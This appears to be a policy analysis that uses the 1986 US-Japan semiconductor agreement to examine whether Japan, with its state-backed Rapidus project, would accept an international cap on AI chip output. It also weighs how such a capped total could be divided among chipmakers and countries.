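Japan appears to be the only one of the four governments that has pushed its chipmakers to produce less to comply with an international agreement. In February 1987, five months after Japan signed a semiconductor agreement with the United States, its trade ministry recommended that they cut output of DRAM memory by 10 percent. Prices rose, and the Japanese companies that had resisted the ministry made large profits. South Korean companies, which were not bound by the agreement, expanded.

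### A glut of memory

Japanese companies took over most of the DRAM market in the early 1980s. American companies that made chips for sale had 100 percent of the US market in 1975 but only 5 percent in 1986, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Then computer sales slowed and prices collapsed. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the price of a 256-kilobit DRAM chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985. American memory makers lost $2 billion in 1985–86 and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion, according to Tech Monitor. Intel and several other American companies stopped making DRAM.

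In May 1985, American negotiators reportedly asked Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to persuade companies to invest less in new capacity. MITI refused, according to *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm 1993). The next month, an American industry group complained that Japan kept out foreign chips, and Micron accused Japanese companies of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. The US Commerce Department opened a dumping case of its own in December. Its preliminary finding would have put duties averaging about 40 percent on newer Japanese DRAM.

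The case for duties was weak. Irwin, who worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers during the dispute, notes that Japanese companies were losing money too and that their share of American DRAM purchases had fallen in 1985. Flamm shows that prices in this industry can drop below average cost even when no company is trying to ruin its competitors, because costs fall as companies gain experience. But once the American cases had begun, duties would follow almost automatically unless the governments reached a deal by the end of July 1986. The House of Representatives had also voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if Japan did not open its market.

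Japan had often answered such complaints by limiting its own exports. In 1960 MITI set quotas and minimum prices for transistor radios going to the United States. Factories in Hong Kong then used Japanese transistors to make cheaper radios for American buyers, so MITI limited transistor exports to Hong Kong. In July 1985, after politicians from the ruling party called for restraint, Hitachi said it would cut its chip exports to the United States by 30 percent, and Toshiba said it would cut its by 20 percent.

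### What Japan signed

Japan and the United States reached a five-year agreement on 30 July 1986 and signed it on 2 September. Japanese companies would report their costs to the US Commerce Department, which would set each company's minimum price for the American market every quarter. The first minimum prices relied on old cost data, and by late September the American price of a 256-kilobit DRAM chip had almost doubled.

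A minimum price only in the United States would have left American computer makers paying more for chips than their foreign rivals. Japan therefore also agreed to monitor the prices of Japanese chips sold in other countries "in order to prevent dumping", though the agreement did not specify what Japan had to do if it found any. The agreement set no limit on output, but both governments promised to avoid policies that encouraged "inordinate increases" in production capacity.

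A secret side letter dealt with Japan's own chip market, where foreign companies held 8.5 percent. In the letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that this share would grow to slightly above 20 percent in five years, and said it considered this possible. The United States treated the figure as a commitment, but Japan denied having made one.

### How MITI cut production without a law

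MITI now had to raise chip prices around the world, but it had no legal power to make companies produce less. It relied on administrative guidance, in which officials make requests rather than give orders. GATT's *Japan* (1988), a trade panel's later report on the scheme, describes guidance as a traditional tool "based on consensus and peer pressure".

Every quarter, MITI published a forecast of chip demand and told manufacturers to keep production close to it. Exporters who failed to report their prices, or reported them falsely, faced up to six months in prison. In January 1987 MITI also lowered the threshold for requiring an export licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000 per chip shipment. Applications nearly doubled, and some took several months to process. Japan called the delays administrative, but Irwin suggests that uncooperative companies could expect them.

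Many companies ignored the guidance at first. Cheap chips kept reaching other Asian countries, and Irwin repeats stories of traders smuggling chips into the United States from Canada and Mexico, with 25,000 in a car boot. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly among the least cooperative producers, although the agreement was meant to help American companies.

The 10 percent cut in February 1987 also displeased the Americans. Micron thought it too small, while the industry group accused MITI of creating "artificial shortages". Irwin finds this complaint baffling, since the group had demanded higher prices and MITI could hardly raise them without reducing supply. Similarly, in 1982 Japanese companies cut exports after American complaints about low prices, and the US Justice Department then investigated them for a possible cartel.

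On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, targeting products made by the big chipmakers, including NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi. His officials attributed $135 million of the total to continued dumping of chips in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on foreign companies' share of Japan's chip market. The goods made up well under 1 percent of Japan's exports to the United States, but Irwin calls the tariffs the first such retaliation against Japan since the Second World War.

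The companies then followed MITI's guidance much more closely. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased with the tariffs, because they showed companies what could happen if they disobeyed. By November, Washington had lifted the $135 million in tariffs it had imposed for dumping. Japan's government had signed under the threat of duties, and its companies complied fully only after a penalty, so Japan acquiesced more than it consented.

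### Who paid for the restraint?

The price of a 256-kilobit DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, even though chips of that age normally get cheaper. Irwin attributes the rise both to a new boom in computers and to MITI's cuts, which had by then reduced investment in capacity. The agreement also covered EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power, but their price did not jump in the same way. American companies had stayed in that market, so Japanese companies had much less power to make the chips scarce.

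Market analysts cited by Irwin put Japanese producers' profits on one-megabit DRAM alone at $1.2 billion in 1988. Irwin also cites a rough estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that the agreement as a whole cost American buyers $1.2 billion, while foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American chipmakers gained $260 million. On these figures, about 70% of what buyers lost went to foreign companies. Flamm estimated that the higher prices added more than $100 to the cost of a $600 computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*.

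*The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that the minimum prices harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The minimum prices raised profits on memory chips, and about 90 percent of that production was Japanese. They did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could also buy chips more cheaply than their foreign competitors.

The restraint may have continued after the pressure ended. Flamm argues that from 1988 Japanese DRAM makers kept cooperating without open direction from the government. *Flawed Policy*, a review of his later book in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises his argument that American policy unintentionally encouraged a cartel, which MITI guided at first and the companies later ran themselves. Irwin is more cautious about whether they colluded. If Flamm is right, companies that had to be forced to restrain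 output can become willing to continue once it is profitable.

In 1989 the chip buyers IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a group of computer companies to oppose the minimum prices, and the two governments dropped the minimums when they renewed the agreement in June 1991. They also moved the 20 percent figure for foreign companies' share of Japan's chip market from the side letter into the main text, but specified that it was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor. The United States lifted its remaining tariffs in return. The foreign share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, a year later than originally planned, and slipped to about 18 percent in mid-1993.

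### The ruling against informal guidance

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, complained to GATT that Japan was raising the price of chips sold to countries outside the agreement. Japan replied that its requests to companies were not legally binding, and that the companies were limiting exports in their own interest.

The panel rejected this defence in March 1988. It reasoned that a non-binding request worked like a legal order, and fell under Article XI, if companies had enough reason to follow it and the restriction essentially depended on government action. It found that both conditions were met. Japanese companies knew that their government had made a promise to Washington and that it could see exactly who was selling below cost. They had also kept producing and selling more than MITI wanted until it tightened its measures in early 1987.

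While trying to prevent the American tariffs, Japan had told Washington that it "exercised administrative guidance to achieve production cut-backs". That statement was some of the best evidence against Japan, because it made it hard to argue before the panel that the companies had decided on the cuts themselves.

The price evidence was less clear. Hong Kong reported that 256-kilobit DRAM chips cost 20 to 50 percent more in July 1987 than a year earlier, and Singapore reported a 50 percent increase in DRAM prices. But Japan's figures showed the yen price of these exports to Europe rising only about 4 percent between September 1986 and August 1987. The panel found only "some evidence" that export prices had risen after the measures began. It did not need to prove an increase, because it had already found that the system restricted exports.

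GATT's members adopted the report on 4 May 1988 (Jean Monnet Program, 2006). Japan's ambassador still disputed that demand forecasts could amount to export restrictions, but he promised to bring the system into line with the rules (SUNS, 1988). A MITI official admitted that it was "almost impossible" to satisfy both the United States and Europe (Los Angeles Times, *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*). In March 1989 Japan said it would collect export prices only after the chips had left the country (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*).

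A government that wanted to cap AI chips therefore could not avoid Article XI just by quietly asking its companies to export less. A limit on production alone still looks safer, since the panel condemned MITI's production forecasts only as support for an export restriction. If a cap left out important buyers, the producing governments could also face conflicting demands, as Japan did from Washington and Europe, with some countries demanding restraint and others demanding chips.

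### South Korea expands

Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai could sell at the higher world price without following MITI's guidance. (Goldstar's and Hyundai's chip businesses later merged into the company that is now SK Hynix.) At first they were too small to undo Japan's cuts. If producers with a share m of the market cut their output by a fraction c, the others must raise theirs by

mc / (1 − m)

to replace what is missing. With 90 percent of the market in Japanese hands, a 10 percent cut would have required everyone else to produce 90 percent more. If outsiders grew to 30 percent of the market, they could cancel another such cut by producing only 23 percent more. High prices help them get there, by paying for their new factories.

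By the early 1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker. Irwin claims only that higher prices under the agreement "accelerated" the Korean companies' entry. Samsung was already making DRAM in 1983, and the yen's sharp rise after 1985 made Japanese chips more expensive regardless of the agreement. The Korean companies also kept investing through bad years. They would probably have caught up without the agreement, but it is hard to say how much later.

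It is even harder to say how much the agreement contributed to Japan's decline. Japanese companies had nearly half of the world chip market in 1988 and about a tenth by 2019. The agreement discouraged them from adding capacity just as South Korea was building it, and pushed them to buy foreign chips at home. But Irwin and Baldwin show that the minimum prices made Japanese memory makers richer, which should have helped them invest. The minimum prices ended in 1991, while Japan's share kept falling for decades and in many kinds of chip. Japan's last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it. The agreement probably helped Japan's rivals at a bad time for Japan, but it cannot explain most of a decline that long.

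South Korea later sought a similar deal. Micron filed a dumping complaint against Korean DRAM in 1992, and the Commerce Department announced a preliminary dumping margin of 87 percent for Samsung. In January 1993 the Korean industry and government tried to avoid a tariff by offering to monitor export prices and increase sales of American chips in South Korea. They did not offer to produce less. Micron objected, and Washington did not pursue the offer. The final margin for Samsung was only 0.74 percent.

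### How much of this would apply to an AI chip cap?

| | Japan, 1986–91 | A safety cap on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect American chipmakers | Slow AI development |
| Target | Minimum prices | A maximum output |
| Market at the start | A glut, with heavy losses | A shortage, with record profits |
| American pressure | Duties and tariffs | Possibly tariffs and export controls |
| Likely winners | Japanese memory makers, then South Korean ones | Whoever holds the quotas, and any producer outside the cap |

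The episode shows that a close American ally can restrain its most successful chip companies when Washington insists, and that it can cut output effectively without owning the companies or passing a law to limit production. Japan relied on American troops for its defence and on American customers for much of its export income. All four governments still depend on the United States for security to some degree.

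But the cut came when memory makers were losing money and had their own reasons to produce less. SK Hynix, with its record profits, has no such reason now. A minimum price also matters less when demand recovers. Once buyers were willing to pay more than the minimum in 1988, nothing in the agreement stopped Japanese companies from making as many chips as they liked. An output cap, by contrast, would limit producers' growth most during a boom.

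South Korea's position today is closer to Japan's in 1986 than Japan's own is. South Korea dominates memory, depends on the United States for defence and could earn more from scarce chips. It would also have to worry that a rival outside the agreement, such as China's CXMT, would use the profits from high prices to build new factories. Samsung would understand that danger because it was the outside rival after the 1986 agreement. Japan's toolmakers could not expect profits like those NEC and Toshiba made, because a freeze would cut their orders.

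A cap on AI chips would have a different purpose from the 1986 agreement, which could make Japan more or less willing to accept it. The 1986 agreement openly favoured American companies, whereas a cap would also restrict Nvidia and its American customers, so Japanese ministers could present it as a shared sacrifice. But Washington also defended the 1986 agreement on grounds of fairness and national security, and a sceptical Japanese official might suspect that safety was a pretext for protecting America's lead in AI.

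Japanese officials came to resent the agreement, especially the 20 percent figure. When the United States complained in 1993 that foreign companies' share had slipped, a MITI official said that such complaints convinced his side that "we will never again negotiate a semiconductor-type arrangement". The renewed agreement expired in 1996, and the two governments replaced it with an international industry council with no market-share target. In 2021 MITI's successor published a strategy for reviving the chip industry. The causes it listed for Japan's decline included defeat in memory chips through trade friction with the United States and Japanese companies' own mistakes, such as failing to separate chip design from manufacturing. A Japanese prime minister who proposed a cap at Washington's request would still have to explain why the cap would not end the same way, and could hardly do so unless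 South Korea and Taiwan were bound from the start.

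## Would Japan accept a cap while it is building Rapidus?

Rapidus, a state-backed company in Hokkaido, plans to make some of the world's most advanced processors but has not yet sold any. A freeze on AI accelerator output would keep Rapidus at zero while TSMC kept its present sales. Japan would almost certainly reject a cap on those terms. It could more easily accept one that reserved a share for Rapidus, although that would do little for the Japanese toolmakers that profit from selling equipment to other chipmakers.

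### A chipmaker with nothing to sell yet

Rapidus, founded in 2022, plans to make 2-nanometre logic chips using a transistor design from IBM. TSMC began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025. IBM's design reduces leakage by surrounding the channel with the gate that switches the current on and off, whereas the gate in the previous design covers only three sides. Rapidus opened a pilot line in the city of Chitose in April 2025 and demonstrated working transistors that July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*.

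By April 2026 the government had promised Rapidus up to ¥2.45 trillion (about $16 billion), most of it for research and development, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid*. The total is expected to pass ¥3 trillion by March 2028, according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026). The government has also become the largest shareholder. It has bought ¥250 billion of shares and plans to buy another ¥400 billion by fiscal 2029, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 400 B. Yen More in Rapidus*.

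Private investors have been more cautious. In February, Rapidus (2026) announced ¥167.6 billion from 32 companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank. The company's business plan calls for a total of ¥7 trillion, up from an earlier estimate of about ¥5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the successor to MITI, hopes that private investors will eventually put in about ¥1 trillion and that banks will lend more than ¥2 trillion.

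The government's February investment gave it only 11.5 percent of the votes in Rapidus, but it also owns a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions, and non-voting shares that it can convert into voting shares if the company is heading for insolvency. Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026) reports that conversion could raise its votes to as much as 40 percent. According to METI slides, Rapidus's finance chief told reporters that the figure could exceed two-thirds with the share purchases still to come. The government therefore has more influence over Rapidus than over most Japanese chip companies. But it cannot use a veto to order a factory to make fewer chips, and METI's criteria for using the veto refer to the government's semiconductor goals, which call for more production.

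In November, Bloomberg and Jiji Press reported that the project was falling behind. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) describes difficulty turning the transistors into SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. METI denied the reports, and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, insisted that the original plan still held, according to FACTA's *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026).

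Three weeks later Rapidus announced a delay. It still expects to produce some chips by March 2028, but others won't be produced until the year ending March 2029 or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. The delayed chips are the high-performance ones for AI, and a standard version for cars and robots will come first, according to 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*.

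Rapidus says it is talking to more than 60 potential customers, most of them foreign. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that none had committed to buying in volume as of July. METI is trying to create some demand itself. It has offered Fujitsu up to ¥58.5 billion and IBM Japan up to ¥17.5 billion to develop AI chips that Rapidus would probably manufacture (TrendForce, 2026).

### The foreign plants in Kumamoto and Hiroshima

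Japan has also paid foreign companies to build plants there. The maximum subsidies below come from a METI table from October 2025. The process and opening date for TSMC's second plant reflect the upgrade that Taiwan approved in March 2026.

| Plant | Product | Maximum subsidy | First shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Kumamoto 1 | Logic at 12 to 28 nanometres | ¥476 billion | December 2024 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto 2 | Logic at 3 nanometres | ¥732 billion, granted for older processes | 2028 |
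| Micron, Hiroshima | Three successive generations of DRAM | ¥713 billion | 2023, early 2026 and mid-2028 |

A cap would barely affect TSMC's first plant in Japan, whose processes are too old for leading accelerators. TSMC's second plant could make accelerators, and Micron could stack its newest DRAM into HBM. Both projects are due to start shipping in 2028, and Rapidus's AI chips will come that year or later. A freeze based on output in 2026 or 2027 would therefore use a baseline from before any of the three projects had made its first sales.

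If a treaty gave quotas to companies, TSMC could use its whole quota in Taiwan and leave its second Kumamoto plant short of work. Japan would then have subsidised a factory that stood idle because its Taiwanese owner had to limit its output.

### What a quota does to the cost of a wafer

Quotas based on past output would favor companies that built factories early. TSMC would receive a large quota, while Rapidus would receive none. South Korea's science minister has made a similar complaint about AI models, but Japan could make it about a factory that taxpayers have already financed.

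Even a small quota could leave Rapidus in trouble, because a fab's main costs do not fall when it makes less. If F is the yearly fixed cost, N the number of wafers and v the cost of materials for each one, the average cost per wafer is

c = F / N + v.

According to Tom's Hardware, Rapidus plans to start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, which would take an estimated ¥4 trillion of investment. Suppose it writes off that sum over eight years, at ¥500 billion a year, spends another ¥100 billion a year on staff, power and maintenance, and pays ¥500,000 a wafer for materials. The write-off period, the annual running costs and the materials cost are invented.

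| Wafers a month | Wafers a year | Fixed cost per wafer | Total cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 300,000 | ¥2.0 million | ¥2.5 million |
| 12,500 | 150,000 | ¥4.0 million | ¥4.5 million |
| 6,000 | 72,000 | ¥8.3 million | ¥8.8 million |

Capping Rapidus at half its plant's capacity would raise its cost per wafer by 80 percent. If Rapidus still had to sell wafers for what they cost to make at full capacity, someone would have to cover a loss of ¥300 billion a year, twice what the government paid for its Rapidus shares in June. A one-fifth cut at TSMC would raise its fixed cost per wafer by only 25 percent.

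The table leaves out two effects. Engineers improve a new process partly by running wafers through it, so a small quota could keep the share of working chips low for longer. But a cap would also make chips scarce, so Rapidus could charge more for any it was allowed to sell.

The government would bear much of the loss. METI is considering a ¥550 billion guarantee on loans to Rapidus, to be used after "unforeseeable market changes", according to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026). If a freeze pushed the company towards insolvency, the state might have to honour that guarantee and convert its shares, which could leave it in control of a factory idled by a treaty it had signed.

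### Do the toolmakers want the same thing?

Japan's other interest is selling machines, wafers and photoresist to the world's fabs. In its slides, METI counts Japan among the strongest countries in equipment and materials but puts Japan's share of the chip market below 10 percent. Japanese suppliers of equipment and materials already earn money from the AI boom, while Rapidus has no commercial output.

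A freeze would hurt both Japan's toolmakers and Rapidus, but their interests conflict over what might replace it. Tokyo Electron gains when TSMC and Samsung expand, while Rapidus would gain if they had to stop expanding. The METI slides cover rivals' plans in detail, including reports that TSMC could add three 2-nanometre fabs in Taiwan with a combined capacity of 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Those fabs could take Rapidus's customers, but they would also need machines, some of them Japanese.

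Letting Rapidus expand under a cap would not make up for the toolmakers' losses. Rapidus's entire ¥7 trillion plan, about $45 billion over several years, is smaller than the 76.8 trillion won (about $57 billion) that Samsung expects to invest in its chip business in 2026 alone. A Japanese negotiator who won a quota for Rapidus would therefore still face opposition from Tokyo Electron.

### Which interest carries more weight in Tokyo?

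Rapidus appears to matter to Japan's government, judging by its spending and speeches. The government planned to set aside ¥1.24 trillion for AI and semiconductors in the fiscal 2026 budget, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget*. Rapidus has received ¥781.5 billion in approved research funding and new share capital for that year, although some of this may come from other budgets. Takaichi calls it a national project that must succeed. Akazawa told guests at a Rapidus opening ceremony in April that one executive's enthusiasm had given him goosebumps, according to METI.

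The government wants Japan to make many more chips of every kind. Chips made there bring in about ¥5 trillion a year, according to *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026), a set of proposals from JEITA, the electronics industry association. The official targets are ¥15 trillion for 2030 and ¥40 trillion for 2040. Jiji Press' *U.S. Chip Project Significant for Japan-U.S. AI Edge* reports that in October Akazawa praised a Japanese-financed chip plant in New York as a way for Japan and the United States to gain an advantage in AI. A minister who supported a freeze would contradict most of what the government has said about chips.

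Budgets can be misleading, however, because governments subsidise companies that need help, and Tokyo Electron makes large profits without it. One of the company's executives also sits on the government's working group on AI and chips, alongside Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike. The toolmakers could therefore probably put their case to the government before Japan signed an agreement.

Rapidus has become a test of the government's competence, so ministers would probably find it very hard to sign a text that excluded it. The toolmakers' losses would probably matter more when Japan decided how strict a cap it could tolerate and how much compensation to ask for. These are inferences from spending and speeches, since no Japanese minister appears to have discussed a cap.

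### Why Japan might still agree

Ministers would find a cap easier to accept if they lost confidence in Rapidus. The company has struggled with its SRAM, still has to win large orders and has postponed its most valuable products. Doubts are growing in Japan. According to Global Times, Nikkei quoted the analyst Satoru Oyama as saying that reports of slow development were becoming more frequent. FACTA has suggested that the project will end up as a TSMC factory. If Rapidus were failing anyway, an international agreement would let ministers scale it back without admitting that it had failed.

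They do not seem ready for that. Akazawa defended the schedule until shortly before it slipped, and the planned share purchases run to fiscal 2029. Even a commercially troubled Rapidus would give Japan a source of advanced processors if a conflict cut off supplies from Taiwan. A cap could strengthen this reason for supporting Rapidus, because Japan would have fewer other sources of chips during a shortage.

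Reserving a share of the capped output for Rapidus would be a more promising offer. Rapidus now has to persuade customers to leave a more experienced manufacturer. Under a cap, TSMC would have to turn some customers away, and they might accept a newcomer's higher prices or slower progress. Koike says Rapidus will put speed ahead of mass production, which could suit a company with a limited quota. But the quota would do little for Rapidus if its chips did not work.

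Other governments would have a reason to make such an offer, because a successful Rapidus outside the cap could seriously weaken it. If each wafer held 60 large processors and half of them worked, a plant processing 25,000 wafers a month could make nine million processors a year, enough for 4.5 million accelerators with two processors each. The accelerators would also need memory and packaging, and the plant may never run that well, but supporters of a cap would still want it covered. Japan's bargaining position would improve as the plant got closer to working, so Tokyo might prefer to delay serious talks until 2028 or later.

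Rapidus could also make chips that the cap did not cover. Its schedule already puts chips for cars and robots first. That order fits the government's view, in Cabinet Office and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), that competition in AI is shifting from the scale of training to skill in applying AI in factories, hospitals and other workplaces. Officials think Japan's manufacturing experience gives it an advantage there. If they are right, a limit on data-centre accelerators would hurt Japan less than the present boom suggests.

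These chips probably could not fill the plant at first. ANSA, citing Nikkei, reports that Rapidus will make the standard version in limited volumes and that its largest orders will probably be for AI components. The Chitose fab would also need inspectors, since it would make both kinds of chip in the same building. Japan would have a strong interest in how a treaty defined an accelerator, because a low threshold for computing power could restrict the processors used in advanced robots and remove the market that made the cap tolerable.

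## How could a capped total be divided among firms and countries?

Governments could agree on the size of a cap and still fail to agree on how to divide it. Suppose they settle on 100 units a year, but to sign, Taiwan insists on at least 75, the United States on at least 20, and South Korea and Japan on at least 5 each. Those minimums add up to 105, so no division can satisfy everyone. The easiest solution would be to raise the cap to 105, which would weaken it.

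Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the size of each country's quota to an international agreement. They would also let governments change the quotas later in response to risk, demand, geopolitics or stockpiles, and countries would argue over the sizes again each time.

### Who makes the chips now?

TSMC would claim nearly all of the processors. It has about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication, according to Epoch AI. According to Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2025), it also makes close to 99 percent of the wafers for the ten biggest companies in custom AI server chips, which firms such as Google design for their own data centres. Its share of all accelerators made outside China is probably between these two figures.

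TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market is lower. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts it at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9 percent and China's SMIC at 5.4 percent. These figures cover all kinds of chips, so they would be a poor basis for dividing a capped total of accelerators.

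Samsung, Intel and Rapidus would also claim shares of the processor total, as would SMIC if China joined. Intel makes advanced processors in the United States, and the American government has owned about a tenth of the company since 2025. The government would therefore have its own reason to ask for a share for Intel, even though Intel has few AI customers.

Only three companies would claim HBM quotas, but their shares have shifted quickly. The table uses revenue figures from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

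| Baseline for HBM quotas | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | South Korea's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 79% |
| Average of the four quarters to June 2026 | 55% | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| April–June 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 83% |

Setting the baseline a year later would more than double Samsung's quota and cut SK Hynix's by over a fifth, while South Korea's total would barely change. Samsung might want an even later baseline, since Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, expects it to have the largest HBM share in 2027, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). A treaty would presumably count chips or gigabytes instead of revenue, which would give somewhat different shares.

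### Five ways to divide 100 units

A past-output rule gives each producer the share it had during an earlier baseline period. Equal percentage cuts reduce every producer's present output by the same fraction. An installed-capacity rule sets shares based on how much each producer's factories could make, whether or not the producer has the orders. In an auction, producers bid for permits to make chips. A reserve sets aside part of the total for newcomers and divides the rest by one of the other rules.

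Suppose the world now makes 125 units of accelerator processors and a treaty caps the total at 100. TSMC makes 85 percent of them in Taiwan and 8 percent in Arizona, Samsung makes 5 percent, Intel 2 percent and Rapidus none. These shares are invented, since TSMC does not appear to publish Arizona's share of AI chip output, and so are the other assumptions behind the table:

- The past-output baseline comes from before most of Arizona's growth.
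- Samsung and Intel have advanced production lines with few AI orders.
- TSMC's plants in Taiwan have the lowest costs, so they can bid the most in an auction.
- The reserve gives 6 units to Rapidus and 4 to Intel, and present output decides the other 90.

| Rule | TSMC in Taiwan | TSMC in Arizona | Samsung | Intel | Rapidus | Larger share than now | Smaller share than now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
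| Equal cuts | 85 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Past output | 92 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | TSMC in Taiwan | TSMC in Arizona, Intel |
| Installed capacity | 70 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 1 | Everyone else | TSMC in Taiwan |
| Auction | 90 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | TSMC in Taiwan | TSMC in Arizona, Samsung, Intel |
| Reserve of 10 | 76.5 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6 | Intel, Rapidus | TSMC, Samsung |

Some producers could expand under an agreement meant to reduce output. Samsung now makes 6.25 units, so a quota of 10 units based on installed capacity would let it make 60 percent more. TSMC's Taiwanese plants would have to cut their output by about a third.

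Installed capacity is also hard to define. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. Most of the other wafers went into products such as phones and PCs. If a treaty counted every line that could make AI chips, Samsung and Intel could claim quotas for lines that have never made any. Counting packaging lines instead would give TSMC almost the entire quota.

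TSMC would probably win most of the permits in an auction but still dislike paying for them. If a unit earned TSMC a profit of 10 and Samsung 6, TSMC could win the permit by bidding slightly more than 6, which would leave it slightly less than 4. Taiwan's government could keep the auction revenue if it auctioned a national quota under its own trade law. In a worldwide auction, the revenue might go to a common fund instead, in which case Taiwan would lose both output and income.

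Governments could also let producers sell their quotas. Samsung might then sell its unused quota to TSMC, and most chips would come from the same few fabs under any of the five rules. The choice of rule would mainly affect who got paid for quotas. A government that wanted factories and jobs, as Japan does, would probably object to such sales.

### Do Arizona's wafers belong to Taiwan?

TSMC's second Arizona fab should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026). A third could follow as early as 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說四大焦點* (2026). A treaty could count wafers from these plants against the quota of the United States, where the plants are located, TSMC, which owns them, or Taiwan, where TSMC has its headquarters. The table applies each option to the present shares in the illustration.

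| Arizona's 8 units count against | Resulting quotas | What Taiwan would then want |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Taiwan 85, United States 10, South Korea 5 | National shares that never change |
| TSMC | TSMC 93, Samsung 5, Intel 2 | TSMC to use its quota at home |
| Taiwan | Taiwan 93, South Korea 5, United States 2 | Less production in Arizona |

Counting chips by where they are made could protect Taiwan if national shares stayed fixed, because TSMC could not use a Taiwanese quota in Arizona. But the United States, which wants 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain, would have a large say in setting those shares. If it obtained 40 percent of the capped total and South Korea kept its 5 percent, Taiwan would be left with 55 percent, losing more than a third of its share.

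Chip output can grow in Arizona and Taiwan at the same time without a cap, but under a cap every unit added in Arizona has to come from another producer's quota, and Taiwan has most of the units. The United States could therefore use a safety treaty to move chip production out of Taiwan. A treaty that updated national shares every few years to match capacity would have a similar effect, since the United States could raise its share by getting more fabs built on its own soil.

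If chip output were counted by the fab's owner, TSMC could choose where to make its share. Its costs favour Taiwan, since it expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years, according to NOWnews. The planned American chip tariffs could push it towards producing in the United States, because the January trade deal limits its tariff-free imports to 1.5 times the capacity of its finished American plants.

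If TSMC has a worldwide quota T, makes A in the United States and ships a fraction u of its Taiwanese output there, it avoids the tariffs only if

u(T − A) ≤ 1.5A, or A ≥ uT / (1.5 + u).

If TSMC had a quota of 93 units and sent 70 percent of its Taiwanese output to the United States, it would need to make about 30 units there, and Taiwan would keep 63 of its 85. This estimate is rough because Washington has not yet imposed the wider chip tariffs and the allowance covers other chips too. The allowance also depends on capacity, so TSMC could qualify with a half-idle American fab, though that would be expensive.

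Counting wafers made in Arizona against Taiwan's quota would give Taipei the most control. But each of those wafers would use up quota that could support jobs in Taiwan, so Taipei would have a reason to want the Arizona lines closed. Washington would almost certainly refuse to let a foreign government decide whether they stay open.

Taiwan might prefer a different answer for memory, because counting by location would give it and Japan part of Micron's HBM quota.

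A fab's owner may soon be hard to identify. TSMC is discussing a role in Terafab, a huge chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. Musk has said his companies would build and operate the factory, and TSMC could sublease part of the site. According to Asianet Newsable, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC must run the fab. If Musk's companies owned the building, TSMC ran the machines and Tesla designed the chips, each of them could claim the quota. Analysts at Morningstar estimate that matching Terafab's full scale would triple TSMC's effective capacity, so the claim could be worth more than all the quotas in the illustration.

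### The rush before the baseline date

If companies expected quotas to depend on capacity, they would hurry to build more of it. Suppose Samsung has 10 of the world's 200 units of capacity and global output is capped at 100 units, so Samsung's quota is 5. If it doubled its capacity while others added none, its quota would rise to about 9.5. If everyone doubled, its quota would return to 5, and the world would have 400 units of capacity to make 100 units of chips.

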